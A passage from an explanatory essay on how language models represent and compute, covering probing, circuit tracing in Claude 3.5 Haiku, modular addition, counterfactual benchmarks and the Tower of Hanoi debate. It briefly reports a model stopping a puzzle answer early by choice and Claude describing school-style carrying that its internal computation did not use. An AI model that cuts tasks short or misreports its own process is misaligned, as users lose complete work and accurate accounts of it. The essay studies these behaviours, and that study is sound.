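Othello and orbits follow exact rules, but ordinary text describes the world incompletely and often incorrectly. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) tested whether Llama 2, a family of text-trained models with 7 to 70 billion weights, represents places and dates. The researchers ran names through the models, recorded the vector at each name's last token, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from weighted sums of the vector's entries. The predicted coordinates formed a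 world map. *More than Correlation* (2023) found similar results for cities in two other language models, and probes trained on geographical distance also worked.

Newer probes can find more complicated shapes than the straight line an ordinary linear probe finds. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used names such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" to study how the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 encodes the release dates of 29,503 songs, books and films. Its probe looks for several smooth functions of the date that can be read from the activations and that together can describe a curve. The same method found a curved surface for 17,381 places in the mainland United States.

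A model may not use the map that a probe can read from it. The model could encode only that Houston is in Texas and Miami is in Florida. A probe could then assign each state its average coordinates and place both cities roughly correctly, even if the model did not represent where the two states are relative to each other. Testing whether the model uses a map would require an intervention like the one on the Othello board. For example, researchers could shift the model's internal position for Marseille to Norway, then ask about the city's climate, its neighbours and its distance to Rome. If the model used a map, all these answers should change together.

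Researchers have shown that text-trained models use some of their other internal structure. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "feature" for the Golden Gate Bridge, a direction in the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, but only weakly to similar bridges. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its own physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This shows that the feature affects the output, although a value that high never occurs in normal use. But a feature for one bridge doesn't show how the bridge relates to other places, as a map would.

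Models also need to keep track of which property belongs to which thing. If a text describes a red box with a key in it and a green box with a ring, a list of the four things is not enough to tell where the key is. Millière and Buckner cite work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models add a shared label to the vectors of things that belong together. An internal model of a described situation requires this kind of tracking, among other things. But Millière and Buckner consider it controversial whether language models use internal structures that mirror those of the real world.

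In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested text-trained models for consistency, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. It scored 0.21 on this test, where a consistent model would score 1. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but the result shows that a text-trained model can solve puzzles perfectly and still fail a test of consistency.

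### Weak and strong world models

A system has a world model, in a weak sense, if relations among its internal states match relations among the things it deals with, and its success depends on that match. Othello-GPT qualifies because researchers could read the board position from its activations and change its moves by changing the position encoded there. Experiments have shown that models trained on text use information about grammar and particular things, but the probes for places and dates don't show that a model's success depends on an internal map.

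A strong world model must also be consistent as a whole, and the system must be able to use it to work out what would happen. Only the Othello network trained on random games comes close to being this consistent. Thinking may not require perfect consistency, since people's mental maps of cities are often distorted. But people can usually find another route after a wrong turn, which two of the three taxi networks usually couldn't do.

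None of these experiments shows a network using its model to simulate the future. Millière and Buckner note that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out possible games before it chooses a move. Its training did little to encourage this, since the moves in its main training set were random and it only had to predict which ones were legal. The next section covers evidence that text-trained models sometimes prepare words in advance. A chatbot can also write out the successive states of a board or a route before it answers, so part of a simulation could take place in its text. The Othello, taxi and orbit networks could not do this, because they could only write moves, turns and positions.

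## What steps does a model carry out between question and answer?

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that the model uses two routes, either of which would give the same answer. In one, it works out that Dallas is in Texas and then finds the capital of Texas, all within one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. The other is an association learned in training that links "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin", without involving Texas.

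### From activations to a graph of causes

Tracing a computation neuron by neuron rarely works, because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. A likely reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore break the activations down into features, directions like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which more often correspond to a single concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how they get from features to a graph of causes:

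1. They train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward networks. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Its training penalises it for activating many at once, so only about 235 are active at an average token. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.
2. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they add back whatever it gets wrong, as an unexplained remainder. They also copy the model's attention weights for that prompt. On this one prompt, the imitation then produces exactly the model's output.
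3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is the earlier feature's activation times the weight of the connection between them.
4. They delete the parts of the graph that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

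Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model output "Austin". A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to the same feature. They contribute 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, for a total of 2.7. If the "Austin" feature becomes active only when its total input is above 2, it needs both contributions.

In the real graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and the two paths meet at "Austin". But the graph describes the imitation, which might reach the same output by a different route than the original model, so the researchers tested it on the original. They finalized how they labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the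 "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". Simply memorising the sentence would not explain this answer. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

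The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas, so plain association contributes to the answer too. Each of the two steps may itself be the recall of a stored fact. The experiment shows the model can combine two facts to get an answer, which a table of finished answers can't do.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming verse is a good test of whether a model prepares later words in advance. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model improvised until the last word and then picked one that rhymed and made sense.

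Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, so the model was partly writing towards its last word.

In a larger test, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 unrelated poems. The model ended its line with that word 70% of the time and usually built a fitting sentence around it. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

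In the carrot poem, changing these features had an effect only when done at the line break. Later positions can use information stored there through attention, so the model doesn't need to represent the planned word again at every step. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, but their transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan. One clear case is still enough to refute the claim that a system trained to predict the next token can't prepare anything beyond that token.

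### Two paths to 95

Schoolchildren add 36 and 59 from right to left: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, using features such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", and arrives at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits. It has a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. For this method to work, the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum.

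The features for pairs of last digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. Before it applies its threshold, a feature just adds up its inputs. For any such feature f,

f(1 + 4) + f(2 + 3) = f(1 + 3) + f(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four numbers in the same places. If the feature is above its threshold for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be above it for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore go straight from the two numbers to "the sum is 5" without false alarms. The network needs a step in between that recognises particular pairs.

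Interventions mostly confirmed the two paths. Suppressing the feature for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a last digit of 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such exact numbers.

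The last-digit features also work outside sums. The "6 plus 9" feature was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6. This is hard to explain as recall of similar wording, because the texts share a calculation but almost no words.

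When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. The researchers traced that conversation too and found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text. A later section discusses what this means for reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

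### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what happens in the model. The cases prove that certain mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common those mechanisms are.

Some of the gap comes from the transcoder, whose average error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward networks of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, without correcting its errors. The resulting model's most probable token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The figure for ordinary text could be higher, because they had left out prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident. Interventions on the corrected imitation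 and on the original had fairly similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer.

The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they show which information moved from one token to another but not why. When the 2025 study traced how the model finds the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial step seemed to work by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to, and the graph could not show that change.

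The method can also get the number of steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a cross-layer transcoder on an artificial logic task whose true circuit was known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and the penalty for activating many features encouraged this. The direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" might therefore be partly an artefact of the method. The evidence for the Texas step is more reliable, because the swap changed the original model's answer.

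According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode worked together to replicate and extend the method. Outsiders can repeat it on other models, but they can't check the Dallas graph itself because Claude's weights are not public.

### Trigonometry or a bag of heuristics?

A much smaller network adds by an exact mathematical procedure. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and several colleagues trained a one-layer transformer only on addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again at 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

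The network places each number on a circle and represents it by a cosine and a sine. It then combines the two numbers in a way that matches a school formula:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 run around the circle. With a similar formula for the sine, the network gives every possible answer c the score

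cos(w(a + b − c))

This equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for all others. With k = 1, however, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k. With k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61, while one off by 17 scores 0.99. The right answer always has the highest total. If the network used just these two values, the total would be 2 for the right answer, 0.39 for the answer off by one and 1.58 for the one off by 17.

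The network memorised its examples early in training and only later came to rely on the trigonometric procedure. The training goal was the same throughout, which is further evidence that the goal doesn't determine the method.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models do something similar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that they do. According to a summary by Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found repeating patterns in the vectors that language models use for whole numbers. A few dimensions corresponded to a number's size and to its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers kept only these dimensions, the models could still do much of the arithmetic.

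Nikankin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as activating when the result lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder after division. Each rule raises the scores of many possible answers, and the right answer scores highest because it fits the most rules. They call this a "bag of heuristics", a term other researchers also used for Othello-GPT.

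Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the same computation. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" is active for sums of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. We can describe it as a rule about last digits or as a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5 and shorter lengths. Both descriptions are also compatible with the estimate of the sum's size. Ordinary addition needs that estimate to distinguish 85 from 95, whereas addition modulo 113 doesn't need one because the numbers wrap around to 0 after 112.

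Some findings don't fit the trigonometric account. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 95, and these features don't repeat at regular intervals. Almost none of the features they studied represented the complete answer before the very last layers. They conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least, reaches its answer through several intermediate heuristics rather than the single coherent procedure a programmer would write.

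### Variables and syllogisms

Computer programs offer a stricter test of whether a network can follow a rule. Suppose a program contains the lines a = 4, b = 9, c = a and d = c. Finding the value of d requires tracing it back through c and a to 4, and ignoring b. Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer on such programs in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025). The programs contained chains of assignments up to four steps long, with other chains as distractions.

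During training, the network first guessed among the numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chains. Researchers intervened on its activations and found that it used the running sum of vectors at each token as a kind of memory with addresses. Attention heads copied the content of one position to another, following the chain one link at a time. This is close to what programmers call looking up a variable. Like the network for modular addition, though, this one was trained only on its one task.

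In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2025), Kim, Valentino and Freitas studied how models trained on ordinary text complete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are …". They found a circuit that suppresses the middle term, B, which leaves C as the conclusion. Interventions indicated that this circuit was necessary and sufficient for the types of syllogism the models handled reasonably well.

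The circuit works with letters that mean nothing, so it responds to the form of the argument. With real words, other attention heads that carry world knowledge interfere. For example, "All whales are fish" and "All fish have gills" imply that all whales have gills, but knowledge about whales favours a different answer. The researchers conclude that the models learn a way of drawing inferences that carries over to new content but isn't an abstract rule of logic, because what the model has learned about the world can interfere with it. People are also more likely to reject a valid argument when they don't believe its conclusion.

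"Algorithm" and "heuristics" are therefore both correct descriptions, but of different tasks. The networks trained on modular addition and variables had to solve one kind of problem with an exact answer, and a general procedure covered every case. A language model has to predict all sorts of text, in which sums are rare, so its training may have rewarded only a collection of rules that gets two-digit sums right. A model can also use both methods for a single answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" through the intermediate step "Texas" and also by direct association.

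The two paths to 95 are also an algorithm in the broad sense of a series of steps that leads to the right result. But when people contrast algorithms with pattern completion, they are usually asking whether one procedure works for all cases. The school method works for numbers of any length, while combining a table of last digits with a rough estimate does not, because longer numbers would require a far more precise estimate.

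### Words the model is ready to say

Graphs of features take a lot of work to read. A newer method gives a quicker view of intermediate steps by asking which words the activations at some layer would tend to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It refines the logit lens, which ignores the layers still to come, by including their average effect:

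lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

The vector h comes from an intermediate layer, and W_U turns a final vector into scores for tokens, as before. The matrix J describes how, on average over a thousand texts, a small change to h changes the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. Suppose h is (0, 1) and J turns it into (2, 0). In the small vocabulary from the second section, "Paris" has the row (2, 1), "Lyon" (1, 0) and "blue" (−1, 2). The logit lens would put "blue" first with a score of 2, while the Jacobian lens would put "Paris" first with a score of 4.

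In one example, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions without changing the other activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The same kind of swap, repeated on 50 prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, led to the matching new answer in 54% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate steps took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model computed the new answer from "ant" rather than from any trace of "6" already in the "ant" direction. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top in that order.

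A single swap can also change the answers to several different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when made at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers somewhere else, or the directions for number words may not be the ones it uses.

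Other tasks did not depend on these directions at all. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
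| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently used another representation of the language to write Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues call such tasks automatic. When they removed the ten strongest of these directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Accuracy barely fell on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. On school mathematics problems, it fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

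The title refers to global workspace theory, which says that many specialised processes run in parallel in the human brain without our awareness, and that a piece of information becomes consciously accessible when a shared workspace makes it available to many of them. The researchers claim that language models have something that functions similarly. It holds a small share of the model's information, and the model can report this information, bring it up on instruction and use it for varied tasks. At any point in the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are active, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

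The researchers do not claim that a model has the structure the theory ascribes to the brain, where signals loop back to earlier areas. In a model's forward pass, signals move only forward. The researchers also did not find clearly separate specialised processes competing for access. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which explains the work to outsiders, adds that the results don't show whether Claude does. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They were not entirely detached reviewers, since the report was still changing while they discussed it with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions.

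The researchers built the lens from effects on the model's words, so it is expected to predict what the model reports. The stronger finding is that the same directions also carry intermediate steps that never appear in the model's output. To test how much the model's answers depend on these directions, the researchers built representations of such steps without the lens and split each into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part made up only 10 to 15% of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of cases, but this fell to 6% when the researchers kept the readable part fixed.

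The lens can only identify concepts that have their own token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It lists words without showing how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. A graph of features shows more of the connections, but each graph explains only one token, and a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers.

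The studies using both methods also examined models weaker than the best current ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku was already a lightweight model when it came out in October 2024. The workspace experiments used larger and newer models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, but these are also behind the best current models. Internal representations may become more general as models improve, since Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. But nobody has shown that the strongest models add, plan or combine facts in the ways these studies found.

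## Do models still succeed when a problem is altered or new?

Companies keep the weights of most of the strongest models secret, so outsiders can't trace how those models compute their answers and have to judge them by the answers alone. A right answer to a familiar question may come from memory, so researchers alter familiar problems or look at problems that nobody had solved before. Models from 2023 often failed when researchers altered a familiar problem. Newer reasoning models do far better on some such tests, and in May 2026 one solved a famous open problem in mathematics. These models still fail at some long or unusual tasks, and researchers disagree about what those failures mean.

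### Why one answer proves little

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, but he was watching the people around him, who unknowingly relaxed when he reached the right number. If the person asking didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong. Quanta Magazine's interview with Mitchell treats the horse as a warning to people who test AI.

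Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence (an underlying ability) and performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). A model's performance can exceed its competence if its training text included the test questions. Reasoning models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the models may have trained on the 2024 problems. Another possible explanation is that the 2025 problems were harder for models and easier for people.

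Models can also fail on altered problems because they rely on shortcuts. Asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, a model can answer correctly because "they weigh the same" usually follows this riddle. If the question is changed to two kilograms of feathers, the same shortcut produces a wrong answer. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of such trick questions.

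Wrong answers can also mislead, because a model may run out of space before it finishes or write a correct result in a format that the marking program rejects. A good test therefore changes one feature of a problem, keeps the difficulty about the same, and checks that the model has interpreted the change correctly.

### Addition in base nine

Ordinary numbers use base ten, in which the digits run from 0 to 9 and each place is worth ten times the one to its right. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. In base ten, 27 + 62 = 89. In base nine, the same digits give a different sum:

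1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine. Nine is one full group with nothing left over, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The result is 100.

Converting to base ten confirms this. In base nine, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base nine.

Adding columns and carrying works the same way in both bases, so a model that had learned this method in general would only need to change when it carries. The features for pairs of last digits that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku would give the wrong result here, because they encode that 7 and 2 produce a 9.

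In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this task and ten others to compare how models performed under normal and altered conditions. One task replaced the programming language Python with an invented language, ThonPy, which numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. Another swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess. To check whether a model had understood the new conditions, the researchers also asked it a much easier question, such as which number comes after 8 in base nine (the answer is 10).

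GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and PaLM 2 did worse on the altered tasks, whether or not the prompt told them to think step by step. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed easier checks of whether it understood the instructions, so misunderstanding them explains little of its decline.

The models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so the training text probably contains more examples of them. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy also fell more slowly in base ten than in other bases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorisation. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base ten and the other bases but did not close it.

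But the models beat random guessing on most of the altered tasks, and models that did well on the original versions also tended to do well on the altered ones. Pure recitation would not explain this. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

In 2024, researchers at Apple applied a similar idea to school mathematics. Their test, GSM-Symbolic, turns word problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. Models of the time became less accurate when only the numbers changed, and they often gave wrong answers when a problem included an irrelevant detail.

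*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that base-nine addition tests only one kind of "what if", in which the changed condition is known and the model works forwards from it. Other questions also require working backwards. Suppose Ana bought some apples at €2 each and a bag for €3, and paid €13 in total. What would she have paid if apples cost €3 each? The solver must first find the number of apples, (13 − 3) / 2 = 5, and then compute the new total, 5 × 3 + 3 = 18.

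GPT-4o scored 93.1% on forward school problems and 68.6% on those that required working backwards. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, fell from 95.1% to 82.2%. Working backwards adds a step, and people would presumably make more mistakes too, so the lower scores don't show that the models recited their answers to the forward problems.

Newer models have largely overcome some of these weaknesses. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models can follow long chains of simple links, such as A equals B and B equals C. DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a chain of thought, got much worse as the problems grew. Two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, had an error rate of only about 1% on the largest problems. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 could handle little more than a single link. All of these models have fixed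 weights and predict the next token, so neither property can explain why some of them failed.

Open-ended questions remain harder for models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models to work out the consequences of an altered premise in free text, where one change affects several others. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, whose mechanisms are more stable. The score depends on how much an answer covers as well as on whether its causal steps fit together, so a low score does not always mean a mistake in reasoning. By contrast, answering 89 instead of 100 in base-nine addition is clearly a mistake.

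### Apple's puzzles

A problem can also become unfamiliar by getting longer. Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of disks of different sizes has to move from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one.
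- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours and have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
- **Blocks World.** Stacks of blocks have to be rearranged into a given pattern, and only the top block of a stack can move.

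The researchers ran each puzzle size 25 times per model and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, reasoning models had the advantage. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. The size at which this happened differed widely:

| Puzzle | Size at which reasoning models began to collapse | Moves in the shortest solution |
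|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

Three other results seemed to suggest a deeper problem. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including a complete algorithm in the prompt did not help, even though the models only had to carry it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12. Its early failure on River Crossing may be due to training data, because large versions of that puzzle are probably rare on the web.

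In a June 2025 paper, Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity. A reply appeared within days.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen (2025) argues that the experiments failed to distinguish reasoning from typing. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply raises two main objections.

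The objection about output length is that a model can run out of tokens before it finishes listing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. At about 10 tokens per move, the list takes 40,950 tokens for 12 disks and 81,910 for 13, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can't write out the list for 13 disks even if it can work out the moves. But models already failed at 8 disks, where the list takes only 2,550 tokens, and the limit can't explain those failures. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early by choice. One model had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

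In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks but defended the rest. With 8 disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255. If a model had only shortened its answer to save space, the list would be unfinished, but the moves in it would still be legal. This answers the objection about length well, at least for the attempts that contain wrong moves.

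The critics' other objection, about River Crossing, was right. The original experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution, and counted the models' answers to them as failures. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and reports that most models already failed with three.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, rather than the 32,767 moves themselves. Several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The result shows that the models could produce the general method when they didn't have to write out every move. But Tower of Hanoi programs are a standard textbook exercise, so recall is a more likely explanation for a correct program than for a correct list of moves.

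Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the position the previous moves had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, so long outputs were not the only cause of failure. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled from 4 disks on. They mostly made legal moves but often went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

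In River Crossing, by contrast, the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. A simple pattern solves them. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the same two trips repeat. Everyone stays with their own agent, so no rule is broken. After 98 round trips only two pairs remain, and they cross together on trip 197. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where no such pattern works and the model has to search for a solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the size of a puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty.

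*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) let a model make each Tower of Hanoi move by calling a tool, so it never had to write out a long list of moves at once.

### Small errors over many moves

A sudden collapse may not require any sudden loss of ability. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, mistakes are independent and it never corrects one, then it gets through a whole puzzle of L moves with probability

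P = p^L

| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that is right 99% of the time at every single move would therefore appear to collapse between 5 and 10 disks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this relation around to find the length H of the task that a model completes with probability s:

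H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, H is 69 moves if p is 0.99, 693 if p is 0.999 and 6,931 if p is 0.9999. Making one-tenth as many errors allows a model to complete tasks about ten times longer, even though its accuracy per move improves by less than one percentage point. So large gains on long tasks may come from small gains in reliability, without any new kind of reasoning.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation with a version of the Tower of Hanoi that requires no planning. The prompt told the model to choose each disk by writing the move number in binary and finding the rightmost 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the rightmost 1 is third from the right and the third-smallest disk moves. The researchers labelled the disks in random order, which made memorised solutions useless. Accuracy still fell sharply as the number of moves grew, and the decline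 matched a model in which small random errors add up. The failures therefore look like mistakes in carrying out a procedure rather than a failure to find one.

Shojaee and colleagues had already tried to rule out chance as a cause. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token, and it collapsed at 8 disks. With normal random sampling it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles. But temperature 0 only removes the randomness in choosing a token. If the network gives a wrong move the highest probability, the program will always pick it.

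A constant error rate can't fully explain these results, though. If half of all attempts with 8 disks went wrong by move 40, the accuracy per move would be about 98.3%, and at that rate the model would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks only 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzles almost every time. Each move seems to get harder with more disks, which also fits the early mistakes with 12 disks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also found that accuracy per step does not stay constant in long tasks.

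In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the test to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The models generally did well on easy versions, but their accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a level of difficulty that varied by puzzle. Longer chains of thought did not reliably help, and doing well on one puzzle did not predict success on another.

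The researchers argue that real algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to brittle heuristics. But their paper also gives the formula for compounding errors, and by that formula, accuracy would collapse sharply even in a system that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips. The lack of transfer between puzzles is better evidence for their view. The details call for some caution, because Utsho and colleagues list sizes for several models whose makers have not published them.

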